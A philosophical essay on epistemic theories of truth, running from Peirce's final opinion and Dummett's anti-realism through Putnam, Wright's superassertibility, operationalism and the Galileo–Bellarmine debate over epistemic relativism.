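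The coherence theory has difficulty with errors that everybody shares. On Young's version, if the largest consistent set of present beliefs entails that a free neutron lives less than 880 seconds on average, then that claim is true. Physicists can still say that their successors will think otherwise, but they cannot say that their whole coherent body of belief might be mistaken about neutrons now. They can call Ptolemy's astronomy false by the standard of today's beliefs, but Ptolemy's contemporaries, applying the same theory to their own beliefs, could have called ours false with equal justification.

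A coherence theorist can avoid this result by defining truth as coherence with the beliefs of an omniscient being, because all of physics could then be wrong. But such a being presumably believes that neutrons last less than 880 seconds only if they actually do, so the truth of the sentence still depends on how long neutrons last.

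## Truth as what ideal inquiry would settle on

A coherence theorist can allow for errors that everybody shares, without bringing in an omniscient being, by defining truth as what people would believe if they inquired long enough and well enough. Truth then doesn't depend on what anyone now believes or on any method now in use, but it still depends on inquiry in general. Most epistemic theories of truth take some form of this middle position.

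### The opinion investigators are fated to reach

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American scientist and philosopher Charles Peirce gave a rule for clarifying an idea by considering which practical effects we conceive its object to have. To call a thing hard, for example, is to say that many other substances will not scratch it. Peirce then applied the rule to the idea of reality. Real things cause beliefs, but people also believe fictions, so he had to say what distinguishes true beliefs from false ones. He defined the true opinion as the one "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and the real as what this opinion represents. By "fated" he meant only that the agreement is sure to come about.

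His main example was the speed of light. One astronomer works from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use the methods of the French physicists Fizeau and Foucault. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each investigator improves the method.

Agreement of this kind differs from a vote, whose result depends on the opinions the voters bring to it. Peirce allowed that human perversity might lead everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the species lasts, but he denied that this would make it true. He held that if another species with a talent for investigation came after us, it would arrive at the true opinion instead. In a manuscript, he explained that investigation always involves observation, and that the conclusion we finally come to depends entirely on the observations.

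Peirce had also defined the real as whatever has its characteristics regardless of what anybody thinks they are, which seems to conflict with defining it through a final opinion. He replied that reality is independent of what any finite number of people think, though not necessarily of thought in general. The final opinion determines what is real, but nobody can choose what that opinion will be.

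The weak point is the word "fated". Peirce called the convergence of opinion a "great law" in the 1878 text, but this was changed to "great hope" in a revised version. Nobody has the evidence needed to establish such a law, and hoping for convergence does not guarantee that every question has an answer. Peirce considered historical details "forgotten never to be recovered", and replied that nobody can say what a million years of science might discover, pointing out that astronomers had found out what the stars are made of. But starlight carries information about the stars, whereas a day's writing in 1807 may have left no trace.

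Later philosophers mostly replace the prediction with a conditional, on which a proposition is true if and only if investigators would believe it under ideal conditions, whether or not they ever reach those conditions. In *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, Crispin Wright (2000) doubts that Peirce ever clearly held this "Peircean" view, but notes that Peirce later wrote of what sufficient inquiry "would ultimately lead" to. According to *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion* (Atkins, 2018), Peirce also came to say that truth is what we would believe if we could find the right method of inquiry.

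### Dummett's argument from understanding

The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett reached a similar position by an argument that requires no optimism about science. In "Truth" (1959) and later work, he asked what it is to understand a sentence. He took bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, as the mark of realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the statement that there was an even number of cats in London at noon on 12 June 1586. A realist about the past holds that this statement is true or false even if no evidence could ever decide it.

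Dummett's argument against realism can be set out in six steps:

1. On the realist account, to understand a sentence is to know its truth conditions, that is, what has to be the case for it to be true.
2. This knowledge cannot always consist in being able to explain the sentence in other words, because the speaker would have to understand those words too. At bottom it must be an ability to use the sentence.
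3. Learners acquire this ability from other people's use of sentences, and speakers show that they have it in their own use.
4. Use consists of responses to circumstances that speakers can recognise. They assert a sentence, deny it, act on it or take it back.
5. If the truth conditions of a sentence could obtain without anyone's being able to recognise that they do, no response could show that a speaker knows what they are, and no learner could pick this knowledge up.
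6. So understanding does not consist in knowing such conditions. If truth is to explain what sentences mean, it must be something that speakers can in principle recognise.

Ask Philosopher's *Michael Dummett’s ‘Truth’* (2017) describes one of Dummett's examples, the question of whether Jones, who never saw combat, was brave. We would normally settle it by watching how Jones behaves in danger. If he was never in danger, and nothing else in his life bears on the question, a realist who insists that he was either brave or not must suppose there was a fact about his character that never showed. Dummett saw no reason to suppose there was such a fact.

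### Mathematics without bivalence

Dummett's model was intuitionism, the philosophy of mathematics that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer founded early in the twentieth century. Intuitionism requires a true statement to have a proof, which changes the meaning of logical words such as "or" and "not". A proof of "A or B" must be a proof of A, a proof of B, or a method certain to produce one of them. A proof of "not A" must show that any proof of A would lead to a contradiction. A proof that a certain kind of number exists must give a way to find one.

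A short piece of classical reasoning shows the difference. It concerns irrational numbers, those that are not fractions of whole numbers, and it is meant to prove that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can give a rational result:

1. The number √2 is irrational. Let c be √2 raised to the power √2.
2. Either c is rational or it is not.
3. If c is rational, it is itself an example of the kind required.
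4. If c is irrational, then c raised to the power √2 is an example, because it equals √2 raised to the power 2, which is 2.
5. So there is an example either way.

An intuitionist objects to the second step because it relies on the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", and the argument proves neither that c is rational nor that it is not. The argument therefore shows that there is an example without showing which of the two it is. (Mathematicians have since proved that c is irrational, so the example is the one in step 4.) Intuitionists also reject the rule of inferring A from a proof that "not A" is contradictory. Wright (1981) explains in *Dummett and Revisionism* that classical mathematicians can defend both principles by appealing to bivalence.

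Dummett proposed to generalise this from mathematics to all statements by replacing proof with verification. Bivalence then loses its support for the same reason. Wright argues that if every truth must be knowable in principle, and nothing guarantees that people can know either a statement or its negation, then nothing guarantees that either one is true.

The intuitionist declines to assert that every statement is true or false, but does not propose a third category between the two. Putting a statement in such a category would mean saying that neither it nor its negation is true, and in intuitionist logic "not A" and "not not A" contradict each other. Declining to make the general assertion still restricts reasoning considerably, because any argument that begins "either it happened or it didn't" becomes doubtful where no method of deciding is available.

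The analogy is also imperfect because a correct proof remains a proof whatever else mathematicians discover, whereas new evidence can undermine the best evidence we now have for a historical or scientific claim. An epistemic theory of truth for such claims therefore needs a form of justification that later discoveries will not overturn.

### Understanding sentences through their parts

Realists usually reply that people understand sentences by combining parts they already know, rather than learning each sentence separately. They learn "wrote", "ten" and "sentence" from cases they can check, and they learn how dates work. They combine these to understand the claim that Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on a particular day. The clauses for the toy language work the same way.

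Dummett can answer that this assumes what it should prove. If speakers show that they understand the parts only in sentences that someone can check, the realist must explain how that understanding extends to sentences that nobody can check. The realist has a good explanation for the Austen sentence. If someone had counted the sentences on the evening of the 17th and then burned the page, the fire would have changed neither what the sentence means nor what Austen did that day. But on Dummett's view, the fire could remove the guarantee that the sentence is true or false, once everyone who remembered the count had died.

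Wright gives a related reason for doubting step 5 of the argument. People can have an ability that circumstances prevent them from using. If I am told "someone is standing behind you", I can check by turning round, although I then need different words to express the same claim. Similarly, the ability to recognise that someone is writing ten sentences now may be part of understanding that someone did so in 1807, even though nobody can go back and look. Wright considers it an open question whether this fully answers Dummett.

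General statements are harder for the realist. Nobody can inspect every free neutron, so no speaker has learned "all" by surveying an unlimited collection. One reply, found in *Truth Conditions and Criteria* (Scruton and Wright 1976), is that we understand why certain tests are tests of a universal law, and why one exception refutes it while a thousand favourable cases do not prove it, only because we already grasp what its truth requires. But a follower of Dummett can describe the same practice as a set of rules for accepting and withdrawing the law. The reply that appeals to combining parts works best where the parts come from cases that speakers can survey.

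### Putnam's internal realism

Hilary Putnam had been a leading defender of scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true. He changed his mind in 1976 and defended what he called internal realism until the early 1990s, most fully in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He opposed "metaphysical realism", the view that the world consists of a fixed totality of mind-independent objects, that exactly one description of it is true and complete, and that truth is a correspondence between words and those objects. Putnam thought this required a "God's Eye point of view", from which someone could compare our whole system of beliefs with the world.

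Putnam proposed instead that truth is "an idealization of rational acceptability". Brons (2016) explains in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification* that a theory is rationally acceptable largely because its beliefs cohere with one another and with experience. Concepts partly shape experience but do not produce it, so not every coherent system is acceptable. Truth cannot simply be rational acceptability, because a statement can lose its justification but not its truth. In Putnam's example, "the Earth is flat" was probably rational to accept 3,000 years ago but was not true then, since the Earth has not changed shape. Sankey points out in *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect* that an internal realist can therefore still distinguish knowledge from justified belief.

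Putnam compared ideal conditions for inquiry to frictionless planes, which nobody can make but physicists can approach. Many readers thought he meant a single final state of science in which people could settle every question. In 1990 he called this idea "fantastic (or utopian)" and said that he had never held it. In his view, good conditions differ from statement to statement. For "there is a chair in my study", a person would need to look around the study in good light, with normal eyesight and an unconfused mind.

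### Which things words stand for

Putnam's best-known argument against the metaphysical realist uses model theory, the branch of logic that studies how sentences come out true or false when their words are assigned to things. Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, illustrates it with three words and five things. The toy language can serve the same purpose, with a world that contains only the Earth, the Moon and Mars. In the second column the Earth and the Moon have changed places:

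| Word | Usual assignment | Swapped assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Terra" | the Earth | the Moon |
| "Luna" | the Moon | the Earth |
| "planeta" | the Earth, Mars | the Moon, Mars |

"Terra planeta" is true on the usual assignment, because "planeta" applies to the Earth. It is also true on the swapped assignment, because "Terra" now denotes the Moon and "planeta" applies to the Moon. "Luna planeta" is false on both. The same holds for any number of things and any way of exchanging them. If we reassign every name and every predicate from the original objects to their replacements, all sentences keep their truth values, including those with "not", "or" and "all". So a complete list of the true sentences would not show whether "Terra" denotes the Earth or the Moon.

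So far this threatens only reference, since both assignments make the same sentences true. A second stage concerns truth:

1. Suppose that scientists have an ideal theory, one that is consistent, fits every possible observation and is best by every standard they use.
2. If the world contains enough things, logicians can assign the theory's words to those things in such a way that every sentence of the theory comes out true and still fits the observations.
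3. The metaphysical realist says that the theory might nevertheless be false. This makes sense only if some other assignment is the correct one.
4. Nothing in the theory or the observations singles out another assignment.
5. So the realist cannot explain what it would be for an ideal theory to be false.

A realist can answer the fourth step with the causal account of denotation that Field hoped for, on which "Terra" denotes the Earth and not the Moon because it is causally connected to the Earth. Putnam (1980) replied in *Models and Reality* that proposing a causal theory of reference "is just adding more theory". The words "cause" and "connection" can be reassigned in the same way as all the others.

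This reply confuses the causal theory with the causal connection. A realist holds that the connection itself fixes what "Terra" denotes, even if nobody has a theory about it, just as a key can fit a lock before anyone has described either. Putnam was right that stating the theory does not fix its own interpretation, but the realist never claimed that it did. A difficulty remains, because many things are causally connected to the use of any word. For "Terra", they include the Earth, its surface and the light it reflects. The American philosopher David Lewis added a further constraint. According to van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), Lewis divided classes into arbitrary and "natural" ones. Words then tend to stand for natural classes, which rules out assigning "planeta" to just the Moon and Mars. Someone who doubts that nature is already divided into classes will not accept this, but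 that doubt is a separate objection to realism and does not follow from the logic of reassignments.

### Why Putnam gave it up

In his Dewey Lectures (1994), Putnam returned to the view that a statement may be true even if nobody can establish it. His example was "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe", about a woman whom a jury acquitted in 1893. If the sentence is true, it is true simply because she killed them. We can conceive of what happened even when we cannot check it, and nobody ever supposed that every killer can be found out. He went further with "there are no intelligent extra-terrestrials", which he thought might be true even if people could not verify it under ideal conditions.

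Putnam also came to reject an assumption behind the whole dispute, that there is an "interface" between the mind and the world. If we are directly aware only of our own sensations or representations, it is puzzling how words could refer to anything beyond them. In his internal realism, Putnam had responded by tying truth more closely to evidence. His new view, which he called natural realism, was that people directly perceive things such as tables and neighbours, so the puzzle does not arise.

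There was also a logical problem with defining truth by a conditional about ideal conditions. Take "conditions for inquiry will never be ideal", which is presumably true. By the definition, it is true only if people in ideal conditions would believe it, and they would not. Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher, had published a more general objection in 1982. In the form Wright gives it, the argument runs as follows:

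1. Assume that, necessarily, a proposition is true if and only if people would believe it were conditions ideal.
2. Suppose that conditions could be ideal without people believing that they were. In that situation "conditions are ideal" would be true but would fail the test in line 1, which is impossible.
3. So, necessarily, if conditions are ideal, people believe that they are.
4. It follows that people would believe "conditions are ideal" were conditions ideal. By line 1, that proposition is true now.

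Since nobody accepts that conditions are ideal now, Wright weakens the definition: if people were to appraise a statement in sufficiently good conditions, then it would be true if and only if they believed it. This does not cover a statement's truth while conditions are poor, so it avoids both arguments, as well as Frederic Fitch's related proof about truths that nobody will ever know. Wright adds that we must be able to describe the conditions without saying "whatever it takes to be right", since otherwise every realist could accept the definition.

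The weaker principle also fits the Lizzie Borden case, because a witness in the house would have been in a good position to judge. Wright concludes that Putnam could have kept it. It is common sense that people miss some truths because they live in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Wright's principle rules out only truths that people would miss even in the best position to judge. But Wright acknowledges that it is no longer an analysis of truth. It connects truth with belief in favourable conditions and does not explain what it is for Lizzie Borden to have killed anyone when there was no witness.

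### Justification that survives every improvement

Wright had proposed another way of building truth out of justification in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). A statement is superassertible if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Inquirers can reach some state of information that justifies the statement.
2. Every improvement of that state, whether it comes from new evidence or from closer scrutiny of the old, justifies the statement too.

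Superassertibility supplies the lasting justification that Dummett's generalisation of proof requires. A statement that today's evidence supports and next year's overturns is justified now but not superassertible. Peirce's account, as philosophers usually read it, requires an end of inquiry, when all the relevant evidence has been gathered. Superassertibility requires only a point after which the justification is never lost, even if inquiry has no end. Nobody needs to know that inquiry has reached this point. If the evidence kept shifting for and against a statement for ever, neither the statement nor its negation would be superassertible, so this view does not guarantee bivalence either.

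Superassertibility still differs from truth as a realist understands it. If a forger destroyed the page Austen wrote on 17 November 1807 and replaced it with a perfect imitation containing twelve sentences, there might be no surviving trace of the fraud. Every improvement in historians' information might then support "Austen wrote twelve sentences that day", although she wrote ten. A defender could count what a witness in 1807 would have seen as accessible information, but then all the past events that have left no evidence would count as accessible too. Superassertibility also depends on what counts as justification, so people with different standards of evidence may find different statements superassertible. Wright thought truth might amount to superassertibility in some subjects but not in others. Comedy and morals are more promising candidates than history, since few people think a joke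 could be funny even if nobody could ever find it funny.

### The neutron sentence

For Peirce, saying it is objectively correct that a free neutron lives on average less than 880 seconds means that everyone would come to believe it if investigation went on long enough. Different ways of measuring the lifetime should converge as physicists improve them, as measurements of the speed of light did. In Wright's terms, we could obtain evidence that supports the sentence, and no improvement to that evidence would reverse the verdict. Both accounts allow that all physicists might be wrong about neutrons today, which a theory that bases truth on present beliefs does not.

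Unlike a realist, Dummett would not assume in advance that the claim that the average is below 880 seconds is either true or false. If the average is below 880 by some margin, a precise enough experiment can in principle provide strong evidence of this. If it is exactly 880, the claim is false, but every measurement has a margin of error and leaves open that the true figure is very slightly lower. Unless theory could settle the matter, there is therefore no guarantee that inquiry would reach a verdict.

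The accounts also differ from realism over whether every improvement in measurement could lead physicists to a figure below 880 seconds while neutrons in fact last longer. The correspondence theory allows this, however unlikely it may be, but Peirce's account rules it out, as does superassertibility if truth consists in it. Yet physicists would ordinarily say that good measurements agree on a figure because neutrons last that long. This explanation is straightforward if the lifetime and the agreement are separate things. Someone who holds that the truth about the lifetime consists in what inquiry would agree on must explain how the lifetime can also be the reason for the agreement.

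## Truth relative to a method, a framework or a practice

Peirce expected different ways of measuring a quantity to converge on one value. Other thinkers deny that there is a single quantity for the methods to converge on, or that anyone can say which method is right without already relying on one. These thinkers make three separate claims, though critics tend to call them all relativists about truth. The first is that a method determines what a statement means, the second is that it determines who is justified in believing the statement, and the third is that it determines whether the statement is true.

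Physicists might use a neutron's "lifetime" to mean only what a certain apparatus records. Alternatively, their evidence for a statement about that lifetime might be good by the rules of physics and worthless by other rules. Or the statement might be true for people who use one method and false for people who use another. Only this last possibility would make the truth about neutrons depend on how people investigate them.

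### Rods, light signals and two kinds of speed

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, had a practical reason to distrust concepts that nobody can measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at these pressures, so he had to keep inventing new ways to measure them. Einstein's special theory of relativity had also shaken him. Einstein saw that "at the same time" has no definite meaning for distant events until someone says how to tell, though physicists had assumed they knew what it meant. His procedure was to send light from each event to the midpoint between them and see whether the two signals arrive together.

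In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. We measure a room with rods, but we find the distance to the Moon from the time light takes to get there and back. Bridgman held that these are two concepts, which strictly should have two names. In his view, physicists may use one word for both for the merely practical reason that the two methods agree, within experimental error, wherever both can be applied.

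Another of his examples concerns speed. We normally time a car with clocks beside the road, but a driver could also count milestones and time them with the dashboard clock. The results agree at ordinary speeds, but special relativity implies that they differ for a very fast car, because a moving clock runs slow. At four-fifths of the speed of light, the dashboard clock advances three seconds while the roadside clocks advance five. In those five seconds, the car covers the distance that light covers in four. The driver divides this distance by three seconds and gets four-thirds the speed of light.

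"No car can exceed 300,000 kilometres a second" is therefore true of roadside speed and false of dashboard speed. This is not a contradiction, because "speed" names two different quantities here. Once a speaker says which one they mean, the statement is simply true or false. So even if Bridgman was right, the method determines which statement people are making, but whether that statement is true depends on the world.

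Few philosophers now think Bridgman was right. Donald Gillies objected that if a method defines a concept, the method cannot measure that concept wrongly. Someone who defines temperature as a particular thermometer's reading could never discover that the thermometer is faulty. Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with an endless number of concepts, whereas scientists try to connect many phenomena through a few, and often revise a measuring procedure to fit the laws they have found. Einstein thought a theory can be tested as a whole without an operation for each of its assertions. Bridgman himself accepted concepts with only an indirect link to measurement, such as the stress inside a solid body.

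It is also unclear what counts as an operation. Bridgman included calculating on paper. The physicist Henry Margenau replied that the doctrine is trivial if such work counts and too restrictive if only laboratory procedures do. By 1938 Bridgman admitted that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later complained that he had created a Frankenstein.

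Gillies's objection is the most relevant to truth. If two ways of measuring the neutron's lifetime gave different figures, a strict follower of Bridgman would say that physicists had measured two different quantities. Physicists would then have no reason to look for a mistake, but in practice they do look for one.

### The verification principle

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s, held a similar view about whole sentences. In the best-known form of this view, the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it, and a sentence that no conceivable observation could verify has no factual meaning. The Circle used this principle against metaphysics. The Austen sentence passes the test because someone could have stood at her desk and counted. The principle limits which sentences can be true or false, but it doesn't imply that true sentences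 are true only for people who use a certain method.

The verification principle, which held that a sentence is meaningful only if observation could verify it, failed mainly because of scientific laws. No number of observations can verify that all copper conducts electricity, so this law would be meaningless under the principle. Yet one sample could verify that some copper does not conduct, so the law's denial would be meaningful. Nor can any observation verify the principle itself. Its defenders could call it a proposal about how to use the word "meaning", but others were then free to reject it.

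Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Circle, revised the principle in "Testability and Meaning" (1936–37). He replaced verification with confirmation, which comes in degrees and is never final. He also showed that even a simple word such as "soluble" resists definition by a test. Suppose we say that a thing is soluble in water if and only if, if someone puts it in water, it dissolves. In the logic Carnap used, an "if ... then" sentence counts as true whenever its first part is false. A wooden match that burned up without ever touching water would therefore count as soluble. Carnap proposed this instead:

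*If someone puts x in water, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves.*

This "reduction sentence" leaves open whether things that never touch water are soluble. Scientists can add further tests for the same word, so one concept can have several methods, contrary to Bridgman. In a 1935 lecture, Carnap also insisted that being confirmed is different from being true.

### A number that stopped being a discovery

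People can sometimes make a sentence true by decision. The mole is the unit in which chemists count atoms and molecules, and the Avogadro constant is the number of them in a mole. Until May 2019, a mole was by definition as many particles as there are atoms in 12 grams of carbon-12, the commonest kind of carbon. Physicists had to measure how many that is. The most precise method used nearly perfect spheres of silicon: X-rays showed how far apart the atoms are, and from this and the volume of a sphere the physicists worked out how many atoms it contained. On 20 May 2019, a new definition took effect that fixed the number at exactly 6.02214076 × 10²³. Two sentences thereby changed places:

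| Sentence | Before 20 May 2019 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A mole of carbon-12 contains exactly 6.02214076 × 10²³ atoms | a matter for measurement | true by definition |
| A mole of carbon-12 has a mass of exactly 12 grams | true by definition | a matter for measurement |

Nobody can now discover that the sentence in the first row is false, because the decision changed what "mole" means. The same words expressed one proposition in 2018 and express another today. The convention may seem to have created a truth about atoms, but the number of atoms in any piece of carbon stayed the same. We also can't tell from wording alone whether a sentence reports a finding. A chemist who called the figure correct in 2018 was making a claim about carbon that might have been wrong, while the same chemist saying so today would be explaining a unit.

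### Kuhn's different worlds

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the American historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists depend on a "paradigm", which is much broader than an operation or definition for a single term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* (2014), a paradigm includes problems, assumptions and techniques, as well as the standards by which a scientific community judges its work.

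Part of Kuhn's case is about meaning. He held that "mass" means different things in Newton's theory and Einstein's. To the extent that he is right, a Newtonian who says that mass never varies with speed does not contradict a relativist who says that it does. Another part is about justification. Standards change along with theories, and a new paradigm may fail to solve some problems that the old one had solved, which gives anyone who cares about those problems a reason to resist the change.

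Kuhn also wrote that scientists with different paradigms practise "in different worlds" and see different things when they look in the same direction. At sunset, one astronomer sees the Sun go down and another sees the horizon come up. Kuhn immediately added that both groups are looking at the world and that what they look at has not changed, so this is less a claim about truth than it sounds. His contemporary Paul Feyerabend went further and wrote that our ways of inquiring "make gods disappear" and put atoms in their place. But inquiry removed only the belief in the gods, since if Zeus had existed, he would not have ceased to exist when the Greeks stopped sacrificing to him.

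### Galileo and the cardinal

The standard example of a clash over what counts as evidence is the early seventeenth-century dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine. Galileo had seen the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter through his telescope and argued that the Earth goes round the Sun. Bellarmine warned him not to promote this theory and appealed to passages of Scripture in which the Sun rises and sets. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Rorty argued that Scripture is a bad source of evidence about the heavens only by the standards we inherited from Galileo's side. In his view, each man relied on a "grid" that determined what could count as evidence, and no neutral standard showed that Galileo's was better.

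Kusch points out in *Boghossian on Epistemological and Moral Relativism* that Rorty's relativism concerns justification, not the way the world is. Rorty did not say that the Sun went round the Earth for Bellarmine.

The real Bellarmine was also closer to Galileo than this example suggests. In a letter of 1611 he wrote that he had seen marvellous things through a telescope, although a popular story has him refusing to look through one. In 1615 he wrote that if someone truly demonstrated that the Earth circles the Sun, it would be better to say that we had misunderstood the Bible than to deny what had been demonstrated. He doubted that such a demonstration existed. The two men seem to have disagreed at least partly about how much evidence was enough. In the philosophical debate, Bellarmine is a simpler figure who treats the Bible as a source of evidence in its own right.

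### The argument from clashing systems

Paul Boghossian, a critic of relativism, turned Rorty's remarks into an explicit argument in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) before attacking it. He described an epistemic system as a set of rules about what justifies what. Galileo and Bellarmine share several of them:

- Observation: if something looks a certain way to you in suitable conditions, you have some justification for believing that it is that way.
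- Deduction: if you are justified in believing something, you are justified in believing what obviously follows from it.
- Induction: if you have often enough seen one kind of event follow another, you are justified in believing that it always will.

Bellarmine adds Revelation, on which you have some justification for believing what the Bible presents as the word of God, including what it says about the heavens. Asked to defend this rule, he can only cite the Bible. But Galileo can't defend Observation without trusting his senses, or Induction without reasoning from past cases. The argument then runs:

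1. If there are absolute facts about what justifies what, people can come to have justified beliefs about them.
2. People cannot come to have justified beliefs about them, because each side can defend its own system only by using it.
3. So there are no absolute facts about what justifies what.
4. If there are no such facts, epistemic relativism is true: beliefs are justified only relative to an epistemic system, and no system is more correct than the others.
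5. So epistemic relativism is true.

Boghossian accepts step 1 in a weak form, which requires only that people could in principle know such facts roughly. A sceptic would reject it, because there may be a correct set of standards even if nobody can tell which it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* argues more generally that if all systems are equally hard to defend, that supports scepticism as much as relativism. Steven Hales has argued that relativism is the more satisfactory way to resolve a deadlock. J. Adam Carter replied that a belief may settle a dispute and still be false.

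Boghossian mainly attacks step 2. He holds that people are entitled to use the system they already have without first proving it correct, since otherwise nobody could justify anything. They lose this entitlement only when they meet a real alternative with achievements impressive enough to make them doubt their own. On his view, Bellarmine's system is not a real alternative to Galileo's, because the cardinal reads the Bible with his eyes, expects its text to be the same tomorrow and deduces what follows from it. So Revelation must rest on ordinary evidence that God inspired the book, and Galileo can dispute that evidence by rules they share.

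This last part of the criticism fails. MacFarlane notes in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes* that rules like these give only provisional verdicts, which people have to weigh against each other. Induction sometimes conflicts with Observation, but nobody concludes that one of them must be derived from something else. Revelation could likewise be a basic rule whose verdicts carry some weight. Kusch adds that even if Bellarmine first came to trust the Bible on ordinary evidence, he could still let it override everything else.

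Kusch also gives a modern example of an alternative system, that of the American philosopher William Alston, who argued in 1991 that people can perceive God. Alston accepts the rules of science but adds another, that if God seems to be telling you something, you have some justification for believing that he is. Kusch rejects this rule but finds Alston reasonable, well informed and consistent, and sees no way to refute him without assuming what is in dispute. Kusch thinks that encountering such a system gives us no reason to abandon our own, but does undermine the belief that ours is absolutely correct. Boghossian's entitlement may cover only using a system, not believing that it is absolutely correct.

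Kusch makes a fair case against certainty, but even if no one can refute Alston, there may still be a fact to be right about. Mystical perception either tends to produce true beliefs about God or does not, and Kusch and Alston can agree on that.

### What would a relativist be saying?

Boghossian argues that even if step 2 stands, step 4 leads to a position nobody can coherently hold. In *The Case against Epistemic Relativism* (2007), he explains that the relativist replaces "this evidence justifies that belief" with "according to the system I accept, this evidence justifies that belief". The difficulty is explaining what it means to accept a system. If its rules are general statements about justification, the relativist can't believe them, because relativists deny that any such statement is simply true. If the rules are incomplete statements, like "Tom is taller than ...", there is nothing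 definite to accept. If they are commands, they cannot easily express permission, and evidence often permits a belief without requiring it.

The replacement also removes any recommendation to hold the belief. An atheist historian can say that, according to Bellarmine's system, Scripture justifies believing that the Sun moves. The historian is then describing a system without recommending the belief to anyone. Adding "and I accept the system" only reports something about the speaker.

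Gideon Rosen tried to rescue the version of relativism about justification that uses commands. He proposed that a command to believe something belongs to an epistemic system if the person who follows it would give it up on finding that it led to false beliefs. Boghossian replied that whether a rule is correct then depends on whether it is reliable, so some systems are more correct than others. This is a strong reply because it assumes that beliefs are true or false independently of the system, which the relativist about justification has not denied.

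Crispin Wright objected that Boghossian's translation misdescribes relativism. A relativist may leave "this evidence justifies that belief" untranslated and say that it is true, though only relatively. MacFarlane has worked out such a view for the word "knows". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, whether "Galileo knows that the Earth moves" is true depends on the standards of whoever is assessing the sentence. An assessor with strict standards can correctly call it false, while one with looser standards can correctly call the same utterance true. This view makes the truth of sentences about knowledge relative, but it does not make the Earth's motion depend on anyone's standards.

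### From relative justification to relative truth

MacFarlane suggests a simpler way in which justification may be relative, based on Bayes's rule for changing one's confidence in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, the rule says:

*new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence*

The strength of evidence for a hypothesis is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Suppose that Galileo begins with even odds that the Earth moves, while Bellarmine, trusting the Bible, begins with odds of 1 to 10,000. Both then learn of observations with a strength of 100. Galileo's odds become 100 to 1, and Bellarmine's become 1 to 100. Each has reasoned correctly from his starting point, so in one sense Galileo is justified in believing that the Earth moves and Bellarmine in believing that it doesn't.

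Still, one of them is wrong, because whether the Earth moves doesn't depend on who does the calculation. Two more independent observations of the same strength would raise Bellarmine's odds to 100 to 1 as well. His starting odds affect how soon he reaches that opinion but don't affect whether it is true.

To get from relative justification to relative truth, a relativist needs another premise:

1. By Galileo's system, "the Earth moves" is justified. By Bellarmine's, "the Earth does not move" is justified.
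2. A statement is true relative to a system if and only if it is justified by that system.
3. So "the Earth moves" is true relative to Galileo's system and false relative to Bellarmine's.

The argument depends on step 2, which is hard to believe. It faces Putnam's objection that a statement can lose its justification without losing its truth. Most epistemic systems also contain rules for correcting beliefs that were justified but turned out false, so people who use these systems already distinguish justification from truth.

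A relativist could strengthen the argument by replacing justification in step 2 with Wright's superassertibility, which is justification that no improvement in our information would overturn. Truth would then be relative only if people using two different systems kept disagreeing however much they learned. That is possible where they differ about what counts as an improvement, but the letter of 1615 suggests that the actual Bellarmine would have changed his mind. Even a permanent disagreement would make truth relative only for someone who already defines truth through justification, since a realist would say that one side is mistaken and will never find out.

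### Does relativism refute itself?

Opponents have long argued that relativism undermines itself. If the claim "nothing is justified except relative to a system" is absolutely justified, it is false. If it is justified only relative to the relativist's own system, people who don't share that system need not accept it.

Boghossian himself finds this version of the charge unconvincing. Relativists and their opponents mostly share an epistemic system, so an argument that is good by its rules is good for both sides. A relativist about justification can also give the best answer to the charge, which is that the thesis is simply true, because making justification relative does not make truth relative.

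In 2003 Boghossian tried to strengthen the objection to relativism. He argued that if there are no standards above those of a community, a community may adopt any rules it likes, including rules that support whatever it wants to believe, and nobody could blame it. It could even adopt rules on which relativism is false. Kusch replied that people can change their rules only for reasons that are good by the rules and beliefs they already have. A group that chose its rules to suit its conclusions would no longer be justifying anything. This reply limits how a community may change its rules, but it does not address a community that started with bad rules.

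If all truth is relative, no thesis is simply true, including this one. The thesis can still be true relative to the relativist's framework without contradiction. But we can ask whether it is simply true that the thesis is true relative to that framework. If it is, at least one truth is not relative. If it is only relatively true, the same question arises about that relative truth, and so on without end. The relativist can accept this regress, but can then tell others how things stand only from a point of view they may not share. A relativism limited to certain statements, such as MacFarlane's about knowledge, doesn't have this problem.

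### James and the usefulness of true beliefs

Other philosophers start from what people do with beliefs. William James, who popularised Peirce's pragmatism, wrote in 1907 that the true is "whatever proves itself to be good in the way of belief". In one of his examples, a man lost in the woods finds a cow-path and believes that there is a house at the end of it. The belief is true if acting on it leads him to the house. James held that ideas must agree with realities, on pain of endless frustration, so people may not believe whatever they please. He explained agreement as being led to the reality or being able to deal with it better.

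Russell objected to James's account of truth in terms of usefulness. He argued that it is often harder to find out whether a belief is useful than whether it is true. For example, whether popes have always been infallible is a simpler question than whether believing so has done more good than harm. Russell also thought that James had confused truth with a criterion of truth, which is like confusing a library with its catalogue.

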